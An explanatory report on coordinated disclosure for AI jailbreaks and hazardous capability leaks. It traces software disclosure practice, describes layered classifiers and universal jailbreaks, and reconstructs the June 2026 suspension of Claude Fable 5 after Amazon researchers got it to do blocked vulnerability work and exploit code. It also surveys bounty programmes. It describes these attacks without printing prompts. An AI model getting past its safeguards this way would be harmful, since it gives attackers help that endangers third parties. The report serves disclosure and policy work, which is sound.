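# Responsible disclosure when AI models leak dangerous information or capabilities

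## Coordinated disclosure and what an AI model can leak

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw in a product privately to whoever can fix it, and publishing it only after a fix or an agreed delay. Many people still use an older name, responsible disclosure. The practice developed for software, where a programming mistake can let an outsider read or alter other people's records. AI developers and governments now want to use it when a model such as ChatGPT or Claude gives a user help that its developer meant to withhold, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

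In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, broadly welcomed the idea. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they pointed to new bug bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay outside researchers to report flaws. They left several questions open, including how to grade a reported flaw, what to do about an attack that works on more than one company's model, and how public a reporting programme should be.

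### Why researchers and software companies settled on a delay

In the 1990s, someone who found a security hole could tell the software's vendor and wait, or could publish everything. Waiting often achieved nothing. An article from USENIX, an association of computing professionals, called open communication between finders and vendors "more of a myth than anything". It described researchers posting full details in public forums, sometimes with a working exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in), to push the vendor to fix the flaw.

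Attackers read the same forums as defenders. Spafford (1994), a computer scientist at Purdue University, wrote on the Bugtraq mailing list that he generally opposed releasing exploit details immediately, especially without a fix. He did not object to publishing them after the fix, and he was open to evidence that immediate release would sometimes do more good.

In June 2000 a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy proposed a written policy under which finder and vendor would work towards a joint announcement with a patch, while the finder alone decided whether to include exploit code. That October, Lemos (2000), in *CERT to disclose software flaws*, reported a change of policy at CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled software vulnerability reports since 1988. CERT/CC would make flaws public within 45 days, which gave vendors time to write a patch but did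 not let them prevent publication. It would continue to withhold exploit code.

The quarrel continued a year later, when Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the open publication of vulnerabilities "information anarchy". Schneier (2001), a security writer, accused the company of leading a campaign to restrict such information. Microsoft later asked people to say "coordinated" instead of "responsible". *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) reports that, for ordinary computers and their programs, most vendors and researchers now accept that the vendor gets some time before publication. After nearly three decades of this work, CERT/CC concluded that many of the other controversies have no single right answer.

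### From discovery to public advisory

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability as "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". In standard terms, a finder discovers the vulnerability and a reporter tells the vendor, though they are usually the same person. A deployer runs the product and has to install the fix. A coordinator, such as CERT/CC, steps in when the others need help.

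The most recent official advice to vendors is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity bodies of Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. To see how coordinated disclosure works, suppose a researcher using a clinic's online booking system changes one digit in the web address and sees another patient's appointment.

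She should test only as far as she needs to confirm the flaw. CISA recommends that vendors permit a wide range of testing methods but forbid copying or deleting data, planting malware or taking the system offline. In return, the vendor's published policy should offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and within the stated rules. She then writes a report with a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real) and sends it privately through the vendor's advertised channel. CISA suggests that the vendor acknowledge the report within two or three business days. If the vendor has no channel, or several vendors share the flaw, she can take it to a coordinator.

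The vendor's staff triage the report by checking that the flaw exists and deciding how urgently to deal with it. In CERT/CC's experience, some reports leave out so much that nobody can reproduce the problem, and others describe something the vendor is already fixing.

Meanwhile, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it from the public for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the vendor works on a fix. The length is negotiable, and complicated flaws take longer. But a long embargo can still be risky. CISA warns that attackers may find the same flaw on their own, and that each extra participant makes a leak more likely. If attackers are already using the flaw, CERT/CC considers that a strong reason to publish sooner. If the vendor doesn't respond, CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* allows the agency to publish as early as 45 days after its first attempt to make contact,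 whether or not a patch exists.

The fix for the booking system may be a few lines of code that check whose appointment a visitor is asking for. Ideally, the researcher tests the patch before release, and the vendor's engineers look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product.

The public advisory then gives the affected versions, the root cause, the severity, any sign that attackers have exploited the flaw, and the remedy, and it credits the researcher if she agrees. CISA tells vendors to avoid silent fixes, which are patches whose release notes don't mention the flaw, because far fewer customers install them. Even a well-publicised patch doesn't protect the clinic until the clinic installs it. CERT/CC reduces the process to two questions that each participant keeps asking: what should I do about this, and who else needs to know? The process ends when no further action is needed and everyone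 who needs to know has been told.

With thousands of vendors involved, people also need CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifiers to be sure they are talking about the same flaw. Each publicly disclosed vulnerability in the catalogue gets one record, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. The CVE Program says more than 400 partner organisations in 40 countries can issue the identifiers. These organisations label flaws and leave the repairs to others. The catalogue is growing fast, partly because researchers now use AI to find bugs. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports more than 67,000 new records by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year.

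A second shared system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates severity from 0 to 10. In the current version, scores of 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 and above critical. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes scores for the innate characteristics of each flaw. These scores leave out how attackers are currently behaving and how much a particular organisation depends on the product, and NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS does not measure risk. When a vendor withholds all the details, NVD assumes the worst and scores the flaw 10.

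NVD also cites a condition in the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability that matters a great deal for AI. The flaw must affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means it lets somebody read or change what they should not, or stop the system from working.

### What an AI model can leak

A hazardous capability leak occurs when a deployed model gives a user dangerous information or help that its developer meant to withhold. The model does this by answering a request or carrying out a task, and no file is stolen, as the word "leak" might suggest.

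Developers try to prevent this with safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from giving such help. Some safeguards change the model. Refusal training teaches it to decline certain requests, and unlearning trains it further with the aim of removing the dangerous knowledge altogether. Others operate outside the model. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes a description that puts classifiers in this group. A classifier is a smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Developers can also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns or require proof of identity before enabling sensitive features.

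These measures work in layers, so an attacker has to get past several systems. One classifier may screen the request before it reaches the model, the model may then refuse it, and another classifier may block the answer before it reaches the user. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that some classifiers read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. A classifier strict enough to catch most attacks also blocks some harmless questions from ordinary users.

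A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works for only one or a few requests, while a universal one works across a wide range of forbidden requests, and the same added text may work in unrelated fields. CNAS gives the example of a prompt from ChatGPT's early days that worked for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and prohibited sexual content.

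The distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks matters because developers can make progress on one and not the other. CNAS cites an Anthropic result from January 2026 in which testers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. That result does not settle the matter for the industry, because in April 2026 UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

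The harm from a jailbreak also depends on whether the model only recites dangerous facts or does dangerous work itself. If it only recites facts, the reader must still understand them, obtain materials and act, and some of the facts may already be in a library. The harm then depends on the capability gain, which is whatever the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. A model with access to a computer can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again for hours, doing work that the attacker lacks the skill and patience to do. A jailbreak that extracts one alarming paragraph may well fail halfway through such a task, so CNAS wants assessors to ask whether a jailbreak holds for one exchange, a long conversation or extended autonomous work.

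The two cases also differ in what a repair can achieve. Instructions that someone has already copied remain useful after the developer fixes the flaw. Unfinished work stops when the developer cuts off access, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because anyone can download the parameters and run a copy that the developer cannot patch or recall.

A hazardous capability leak differs from a typical software flaw in who gets hurt. In the booking-system case, the victims are the clinic and its patients, who can complain to the vendor or take their business elsewhere. In a jailbreak, the customer is the attacker. The service has done what he asked, the developer's computers are intact, and the victims are people in a city he attacks or a company whose network he breaks into. They may never have used the model. Software flaws can also hurt outsiders, as when criminals take over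 thousands of badly secured home devices and use them to flood somebody else's website, but those attackers have to break into the devices first. Some attacks on AI systems do harm the system's own users, as when hidden instructions in a web page turn an AI assistant against the person using it.

A jailbreak does not clearly meet the CVE Program's test, because nobody has read or altered the developer's private data and the service is still up. CERT/CC's wording, the violation of a security policy, fits better. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls extensive testing of safeguards "a critical matter of public safety", but still bases its proposed remedy on cybersecurity's disclosure practices.

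### What disclosure takes for granted

In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) asked how well disclosure rules written for software suit machine learning. They wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University before ChatGPT existed, and most of their examples concern image recognition, but their starting point still holds. Programmers write software line by line, so a mistake can usually be found and fixed in one place. A machine-learning model gets its behavior from data, so there is rarely a faulty line to find.

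Repairs therefore tend to be partial and expensive. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to protect image classifiers from pictures with subtle noise meant to fool them. The winning entry trained on over a billion extra images and its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, yet the doctored pictures still fooled it more than half the time. Cost can rule out a repair entirely. When OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, then its leading language model, it decided that the problem did not justify retraining at an estimated $4.6 million. Hardening a model against one attack can also expose it to another. Lohn and Hoffman expect many systems to stay "inherently vulnerable", with flaws that the vendor knows about and cannot or will not remove.

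Lohn and Hoffman draw two further contrasts, which fit chatbots less well. The first is that machine-learning systems often adapt to each user, as a phone's face recognition does, so an attack on one copy may fail on another. A hosted chatbot, however, typically serves the same model to many people, and a universal jailbreak may work for anyone who has the text. The second is that demonstration attacks on machine learning tend to be unreliable outside the laboratory, so they recommend including them in disclosures more often, but a jailbreak demonstration is itself the attack. Their advice to inform users as well as vendors has a similar limit because it assumes that the user is the one at risk.

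The CSET analysis gives good reason to doubt that the software procedure works unchanged for AI models, but it does not show which parts fail for hazardous capability leaks. Which parts fail depends on six assumptions behind the procedure.

- Is the flaw discrete? One CVE record describes one vulnerability, and a vendor can confirm it by reproducing it. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out that a reported problem in a machine-learning model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. How many dangerous answers, out of how many attempts, make a flaw?
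- Can the vendor patch it? An embargo buys time for a repair. If the repair is only partial, what should end the embargo?
- Does the patch reach every copy? CERT/CC notes that cloud services can usually update most customers quickly, while some household devices need physical replacement. Where do hosted and open-weight models fall on that range?
- Does the vendor want to know? A software company has customers who will suffer from the flaw. Will an AI developer look as hard for a flaw that harms strangers? There may also be no single vendor to tell. CERT/CC once published a warning about a weakness in every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, and could not work out whom to ask for a fix.
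- Can users protect themselves? A clinic that reads an advisory can install the patch or switch the booking system off. What can the potential victims of a jailbroken model do with the same notice?
- Does publication help defenders more than attackers? A software advisory tells attackers where to look, but it also gets the patch installed. If nobody outside the developer has anything to install, who gains from reading about a jailbreak, and how much detail do they need?

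## The Claude Fable 5 report of June 2026, from discovery to fix

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of its safeguards, the White House learned of it on 11 June, and by the night of 12 June Anthropic had switched the model off for every customer. Access was restored on 1 July. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

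Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so it offered Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers deliberately set to block some harmless security requests along with the dangerous ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's fullest account of the episode, calls this extra blocking a safety margin. Much of the later argument was about whether Amazon's researchers had got past that margin.

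### How the finding reached the White House

Amazon was an unusual finder because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sold access to Claude through its cloud service, and was one of the first Glasswing partners. It has said very little about its part. A spokesperson told several outlets that governments often ask Amazon for advice on security risks and that the company doesn't share the details. Amazon would not confirm that it had tested the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

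The most detailed reconstruction, *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), relies on unnamed sources. It reports that Amazon's researchers documented the jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic, the first step in coordinated disclosure, but it doesn't give the day or the channel. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

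Other accounts differ. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report, and at least five other companies called the administration that evening or the next morning. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, collects two more versions from the press. Sources told the Financial Times that Jassy had raised broad concerns about advanced models rather than a problem specific to Anthropic. A reporter for Wired heard that Jassy first called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and turned to Bessent when Amodei didn't answer.

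It is also unclear who wanted the test. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, while the Wired reporter described regular testing of a product that runs on Amazon's systems. If the government asked for the test, Amazon owed it an answer. But if Amazon found the flaw on its own, it reported it to the government at most two days after the model's release, before Anthropic had any real time to respond.

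### The directive of 12 June

Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened that Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no further details. Both accounts may be true if the earlier talks concerned a jailbreak and nobody mentioned national security until the afternoon.

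The best-known public statement of the government's case is a 13 June post on X by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) covers the post. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. He said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is not quite a first-hand account.

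In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue, while someone familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's opening position was that "this is not a real issue". Fable 5 stayed online until the government issued an order. The two sides also disagree about the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic later went further and claimed explicit approval.

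The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report on the text, which News Times carried as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary.

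US export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone. This seems to have been the order's purpose. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Lutnick answered "That's the point" when Amodei told him the order meant Anthropic couldn't have the model out.

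Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs an export licence. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he neither confirmed nor denied Jassy's involvement. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. The letter had not gone through interagency review, and he said it didn't need to. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. His answer did not establish what CAISI had found by 12 June, or whether it had examined the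 model at all.

Some critics of the order favour regulation. Senator Mark Warner said in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that some restrictions on exporting frontier models may be warranted, but that they need a transparent process with consistent standards. Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a clear statutory process, but that the order did not meet that standard.

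Relations between Anthropic and the government were bad before Amazon found anything. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had learned that Anthropic was widening access to Mythos, including to a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Sacks denied any link between the order and Anthropic's earlier clashes with the government. Still, Amazon's finding may have triggered the order without being its main cause, and a better reporting procedure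 might not have prevented it.

### How serious was the finding?

All sides agree that a prompting method got Fable 5 to do vulnerability work that Anthropic had set it to refuse, but they disagree about how much that work would help an attacker.

On 12 June Anthropic said it had seen the technique used to identify "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and that other public models could find these without any bypass. Its 30 June account added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku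 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had got into the safety margin but not beyond it.

These are a company's tests of its own product, and they cover only the tasks in Amazon's report. They support the claim that those results gave an attacker nothing new, but they can't rule out that the same method would have produced more on harder targets.

Before the directive, Anthropic had sent the report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, for her opinion. She co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, then took several manual steps to turn the model's output into test scripts. In her view, this was the same finding, fixing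 and testing that defenders do every day. She argues that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence.

Few people are better qualified to judge, but Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Her descriptions also don't quite match. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers were trying to get past Fable's guardrails, and that others could turn the test scripts into proof-of-concept code. Two days later she wrote that this was "not a guardrail bypass", though Anthropic calls it a bypass. The more defensible reading is that the safeguard failed to block what Anthropic had set it to block, which included a lot of harmless work.

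Other security specialists took her side. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* counted over 40 signatories by the evening of 14 June, including executives and researchers at Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia. Within days there were nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The signatories argued that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took the best tools from defenders while attackers kept theirs. They didn't agree on whether governments should regulate AI at all, but iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that they agreed any controls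 should rest on scientific evaluation and transparent rule-making.

Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper, so their letter is weak evidence about it. The letter is better evidence about what other models can do, since many of the signatories work with those models. Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, said the alarm was about Fable's ability to write proofs of concept, which help both attackers and defenders. He said that only the Mythos versions could turn these into fully autonomous attacks, and that Amazon wasn't claiming Fable could search the entire Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) for security bugs.

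Sacks rejected the comparison with weaker models, arguing that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. A better version of this argument, which thezvi presents but rejects, is that if a bear escapes from its cage and eats only two flowers, the problem is still that the bear is loose. On this view, Amazon didn't need to demonstrate a dangerous attack, only that the barrier between the public and Mythos could fail.

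The argument would hold if the method gave access to the capabilities that make Mythos dangerous. thezvi proposes testing this on real, unpatched software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. One person would attack the software using Fable 5 and the reported method, without knowing where the flaw is, and others would try with the weaker models. If the first person does better, the jailbreak provides a capability gain. Neither Anthropic's published comparison nor Moussouris's review describes such a test. On the evidence either side has made public, Anthropic has the better case about the harm Amazon demonstrated, but what else the method could do is still unknown.

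Although thezvi doubted the jailbreak, he thought Anthropic should have told the White House that its claim was nonsense and still taken Fable 5 down while the two sides argued. A source familiar with the government's thinking similarly told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

### How the models came back

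Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington for talks over the weekend of 13 June, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on an agreement that included a joint way of judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger.

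Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations or to its own foreign employees. In the letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes, he reserved the right to change the list and the licence requirements. Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. The government apparently trusted selected users more than it trusted the safeguards on a model open to the public.

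Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after what he called an evaluation of the "diversion risks" (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 was available again the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what technical or policy changes had satisfied the Commerce Department. The failure of the old safeguards had led to the order, but Anthropic says that the government's own testers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

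### The missing steps

If Herrera and Nolan's sources are right, Amazon took the first step of coordinated disclosure by telling the vendor. There was no agreed channel after that, and the finding went by telephone from a chief executive to the Treasury Secretary, then to the department that controls exports, without passing through a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Anthropic says the government gave it only "verbal evidence". Anthropic also had a written report, but could say only that it believed this report was behind the order. The finding had no equivalent of a CVE identifier that could have confirmed the match.

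The two sides also did not share a scale of severity. Anthropic asked how much the jailbreak added to what an attacker could already get elsewhere, while Sacks asked what the safeguard was supposed to block. Both questions are sensible, but they led to opposite answers. On 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that developers have no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to treat as urgent, and governments have none for when to act. By then it had started drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

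Even without a scale, an independent judge could have helped by reproducing the finding and telling both sides what it could do. Moussouris came closest to filling this role, but one party had picked her, and Axios reported that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". CAISI has the technical staff, but it is part of the department that issued the order. Two weeks after the order, CNAS still described the severity of the jailbreak as contested and recommended a standing government process for such reports.

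By Anthropic's account, the government gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the product, while CERT/CC allowed software vendors up to 45 days. Ninety minutes is enough time to switch off a hosted model, but not to train and test a new classifier. Unless officials had offered more time in the morning's calls, Anthropic had little choice but to remove Fable 5 rather than fix it.

There was no working embargo either. The press had named Amazon by 13 June, and Moussouris described the method publicly on 15 June, about two weeks before Anthropic announced a fix. With ordinary software, disclosure before a fix would have exposed every customer still running the flawed version. The suspension served the same purpose as an embargo, because the public couldn't try the method while the model was offline, and customers who regained access got the new classifier with it. Other developers' models stayed online,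 but if Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have got the same results from them without a jailbreak.

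## Where a finding can be reported, and on what terms

Amazon's researchers could take their finding straight to Anthropic, in which their employer had invested billions of dollars. Someone without that connection has to start with whatever the developer has published on its website. Suppose a chemist at a small university gets a chatbot to give her detailed help with a nerve agent. She wants the developer to fix the problem without suing her or closing her account, and she hopes to publish something about it eventually. Her chances depend on whose model it is and on the weapon being chemical rather than biological.

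### Whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw

A disclosure policy usually has a scope, the list of problems the company accepts reports about. Most scopes follow the software definition of a vulnerability. A jailbreak doesn't clearly meet that definition, so the chemist's finding may well be out of scope.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving jailbreaks out of disclosure policies. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) compare AI models with spell-checkers, which will correct an abusive letter like any other, although nobody could report this as a bug. On this view, AI security is ordinary security, except that people now expect the maker to prevent misuse. Most companies' policies seem to fit this view, but Piao and colleagues suspect that many of these companies haven't considered AI yet.

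The comparison leaves out that AI developers say their models should refuse to help with chemical weapons, whereas spell-checker companies don't promise that their products will refuse to correct abusive letters. Cattell and Ghosh use that kind of statement to define a "flaw", which is behaviour that falls outside a model's stated intent. If the developer and the reporter disagree about whether behaviour does so, adjudication decides. The chemist's finding would qualify as a flaw under this definition.

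The definition works best when the developer has been specific. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of the security tasks its classifiers should block. The list includes writing ransomware and finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but not debugging or log analysis. But it is unclear whether a model has strayed from its stated intent if a jailbreak only unlocks requests in Anthropic's safety margin. Somebody would still have to rule on cases like the one that divided Anthropic and the White House in June.

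The definition also gives developers a reason to be vague, because if a developer never says what its model should refuse, reporters have no stated standard to cite. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this by counting violations of implicit policies as well as explicit ones. Drawing on 2025 work by Longpre and others, it doesn't restrict the kinds of flaw a person may report, which leaves more reports to sort.

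### How many companies accept reports

Piao and colleagues studied what AI companies do in practice. They took the product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes in nine AI-related categories and merged duplicates, which left 264 companies. For each company, they looked for a disclosure policy in the contact files that some websites publish for security researchers, on the large bug bounty platforms and through ordinary web searches. They then checked the company's own website to avoid recording a policy as missing when it was only hard to find.

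They found no channel of any kind at 96 companies, or 36 percent. Only 48 companies, or 18 percent, explicitly mentioned AI-related vulnerabilities. Model providers did better than the rest, with 48 percent mentioning AI and only 8 percent lacking a channel. Sellers of data science platforms did worst, with 68 percent lacking a channel, though their products are usually harder for outsiders to reach.

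A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI terms in its policy but still patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through the assistant. The 18 percent therefore includes only companies that state their position on AI. Some of the others might accept a report, but a researcher can't know which ones.

Among the companies that did mention AI, Piao and colleagues found 11 that took a position on jailbreaks. Only 3 of them (27 percent) accepted reports, and 8 refused. One more acceptance would have raised the share to 36 percent. For model extraction, in which an attacker copies a proprietary model by sending it many queries, 9 out of 10 accepted reports. Piao and colleagues think this is probably because the company's own intellectual property is at stake. The contrast fits the suspicion that companies look harder for flaws that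 hurt themselves than for flaws that hurt others, although they may also find model extraction easier to define.

Some of the companies also refused AI reports on the grounds that the behaviour was expected, and others because they saw no demonstrable impact on security. Meta objected that some results could not be reproduced consistently, and OpenAI objected that some problems could not be fixed directly. Google rejected jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. That is a good reason to ignore a rude answer, but it makes little sense for instructions for making a nerve agent, which could be used to harm people other than the user.

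These figures are as of summer 2025, and policies change quickly. At least 20 companies revised their AI terms in 2024, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025.

### What happens when there is a channel

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, cybersecurity bodies and public databases of AI incidents. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. They identified five problems.

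- Researchers can't find the channels. Many of those they spoke to were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's routes, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC.
- It is hard to tell what each channel accepts. Google defines four categories of prompt attack, takes three of them in its vulnerability programme and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. At OpenAI, more than one route may cover the same problem.
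- The forms ask for different things. OpenAI's bug bounty form has 7 fields, while the form at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Most forms ask only for the model's name, although developers also need to know the version and whether the person used it on the website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product.
- Reports rarely travel. Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that developers share them with competitors, even when the same attack could work on both companies' models, so the finder has to fill in another form for each.
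- Few systems help people whose evidence is illegal to possess.

Longpre and colleagues were arguing for their own software, also called FLARE-AI, which sends one report to several recipients. But many of their comparisons rest on published forms that anyone can check. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Anonymity matters to someone who may have broken the developer's rules to find the flaw.

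By their count, nine of the 12 systems allow public disclosure, including the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes for ordinary vulnerabilities. That figure is less encouraging than it looks, because the bounties those two companies run for biological jailbreaks have much stricter terms.

### What five developers offer

In an August 2026 AI Frontiers article, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who have both used these channels, called jailbreak disclosure broken. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak.

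OpenAI's main route began as a competition, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get the model to answer five biosafety questions, starting from an empty chat and without setting off moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

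Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. It runs all year, and researchers must apply to join. Participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the newest model with its working classifiers, so their testing is authorised from the start.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both bounties as covering CBRN weapons, but the published terms of both cover only biology. The chemist would qualify only if her method also worked on the biology questions. OpenAI runs a separate Safety Bug Bounty for the public, but it excludes jailbreaks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to "user harm" and has a discrete fix. Read literally, this exception would still leave out the chemist's finding, because the people a nerve agent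 endangers are not the users.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of its models from its scope, but invites people to email jailbreaks with enough detail for the company to replicate them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to report a CBRN jailbreak safely. The email address is still a weak substitute for a bounty program, because it is unclear whether Anthropic's promise to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days covers a type of report that the same policy puts out of scope.

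Cyber jailbreaks can be reported on much better terms. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, for people who find them in Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't pay finders, but according to AI Frontiers, anyone can submit without signing an NDA, and finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. They may also report the same jailbreak to other developers.

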